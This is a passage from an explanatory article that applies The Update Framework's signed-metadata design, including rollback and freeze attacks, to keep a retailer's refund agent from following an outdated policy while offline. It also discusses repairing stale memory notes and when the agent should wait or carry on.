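Software updates raise the same problem, since an attacker may want a computer to keep an old program with a known flaw. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing updates securely. It uses four kinds of signed file:

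- The root file lists the keys that may sign the others.
- The targets file lists the approved downloads, with a fingerprint of each.
- The snapshot file lists the current version of every targets file, so nobody can combine files from different dates.
- The timestamp file identifies the latest snapshot. An automated process signs it again at short intervals, and it expires soon if nobody renews it.

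The Update Framework's (TUF) *Security* page describes a rollback attack, in which someone offers a computer a genuine file that is older than one it has already seen. The old file's signature is still valid, so TUF also compares version numbers and rejects any file numbered lower than the last one it trusted.

In an indefinite freeze attack, someone keeps presenting the files that the computer already has, to hide newer ones. The timestamp file's expiry date reveals the attack, but comparing version numbers doesn't, because they match. Once the timestamp file has expired, the attacker can't produce a new one without the signing key, so the computer can detect that it may be missing an update, even though it still can't get it.

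An attacker with stolen keys could exploit the version check by publishing "version 9999", after which computers would reject the genuine version 5 as too old. TUF recovers from this by replacing the stolen keys and deleting the stored timestamp and snapshot files.

The retailer could use the same design to publish its policies. The finance office would sign each version of the refund rule, and an automated service would sign a short daily statement that version 4 is current. That service's key has to be online, but someone who stole it still couldn't approve a new refund limit. The repeated signing takes ongoing work, and Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these "heartbeats" as by far the most controversial part of TUF because the threat they address is fairly narrow. The case for them is stronger for policies, because an ordinary network failure, like an attacker, can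 keep an agent from receiving a change.

TUF covers only the files that agents fetch through it. An agent could download version 4 correctly and still have the $200 limit in a note.

### An agent that was offline on 1 March

Suppose an agent in one of the retailer's shops can refund cash from the till while offline. The retailer's signed statements are valid for 48 hours.

| Time | Event | What the agent takes the limit to be |
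|---|---|---|
| 28 February, 6 pm | It downloads a statement that version 3 is current | $200, correctly |
| 28 February, 8 pm | The connection fails | $200, correctly |
| 1 March, midnight | Version 4 takes effect | $200, wrongly |
| 2 March, 6 pm | The statement expires | Unknown |
| 5 March, 9 am | The connection returns | $100, after an update |

For 42 hours the agent follows a superseded rule and has no way to detect this. In a GitHub discussion, developers described a similar gap in cosign, a software-signing tool that relied on its cached files until they expired. One commenter called the effect a "freeze attack" for those days, though no attacker was involved.

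A shorter validity period would narrow the gap but leave the agent without a valid rule more often. Publishing changes early is better. If the finance office had released version 4 on 20 February with a start date of 1 March, the agent would have downloaded it before the connection failed and switched to it at midnight. This works for any change the office announces far enough ahead, but not for emergency changes.

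When the connection returns, the order of the steps matters:

1. Keep the expired statement for now. VMware describes a test of TUF in which the expired local files still serve as the baseline for spotting a rollback.
2. Download a new statement, and check its signature, version and expiry date.
3. Load version 4 and store a deletion marker for version 3.
4. Block the notes, cached answers and procedures that came from version 3, then repair them.
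5. Recheck any refunds that the agent prepared but hasn't paid, and give a manager a list of those between $100 and $200 that it has paid without approval since 1 March.

An out-of-date server might offer version 3 again at step 2. An agent that has never seen version 4 can't recognise this as a rollback and would notice only that the statement had expired. If the server offered version 3 a day later, the agent would have version 4 on record and would reject it.

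### Paraphrases that nobody tracked

All these controls work best on labelled copies. A copy that reads "Small refunds go straight through" has no figure, version or link, so a deletion marker for version 3 wouldn't match it and MemoRepair wouldn't find it.

Recording what was in the model's context each time it writes something prevents the problem for new notes. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, does this for chat messages. To remove a message, it deletes that message, every reply the model wrote with it in context, every reply written with those replies in context, and so on. This catches paraphrases whatever their wording, but it also deletes harmless replies. To delete fewer of these, DeLLM gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages instead of the whole recent conversation.

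The retailer's existing notes have no such links. Searching for paraphrases is worth trying, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a search will miss many relevant records. It would be more thorough to discard the notes and have the agent write them again. Jarmak recommends keeping an unchanged source record and building the agent's working memory from it, so that a company can rebuild the memory at any time. The retailer would leave the old rule out of the rebuild material but keep it in the archive. Rebuilding takes one model call for each session or group of messages, which is reasonable for a rule about money but excessive for a change in the style of a greeting.

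Until the rebuild is finished, the payment system's version check will keep unlabelled notes from supporting a payment, because they don't include a current policy version. The check won't stop the agent from repeating those notes to customers.

### Stopping work or risking an outdated rule

An agent with an expired rule can wait or carry on. TUF reports the problem and deliberately leaves the company that uses it to decide what its software should do next.

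MemoRepair blocks the affected items before repairing them. Without the block, repairs took 52% as long, but every stale item stayed in use until the repairs were finished. Zhao and colleagues also report that removing all the affected items gives a better task score than leaving them alone. This doesn't settle whether removal is better in practice, because their formula deducts one point for an item with no valid replacement and another half point if the stale version is still in use. Leaving everything alone would therefore score worse regardless of how much a delay would harm a real business.

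A company can make its own estimate. Waiting is the better choice if

*chance that the rule is outdated × loss from following it > cost of waiting*

Suppose there is an even chance that the refund limit changes within a year. After a week offline, the chance that it has changed is about 1.3%. If an unapproved $150 refund would cost the retailer at most $150, the expected loss is at most about $2. The retailer might easily lose more than that in goodwill by keeping a customer waiting, so it would be reasonable for the agent to carry on. An agent about to close accounts or pay suppliers could do far more damage, so the same 1.3% chance might justify waiting.

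The estimate assumes that the outage is unrelated to the rule. An attacker who knows that the limit has just fallen might cut the connection on purpose, and then the chance that the rule is outdated is close to 100%. A cap on the total the agent can refund while offline, say $500, would limit the loss in either case.

A safer option than either is for the agent to ask the manager on duty to approve every refund, however small, once its statement has expired. A refund that a manager has approved is valid whatever the limit is. The agent can still answer questions and check orders. The retailer has to write this fallback into the till software before an outage, because it can't send the agent new instructions during one.
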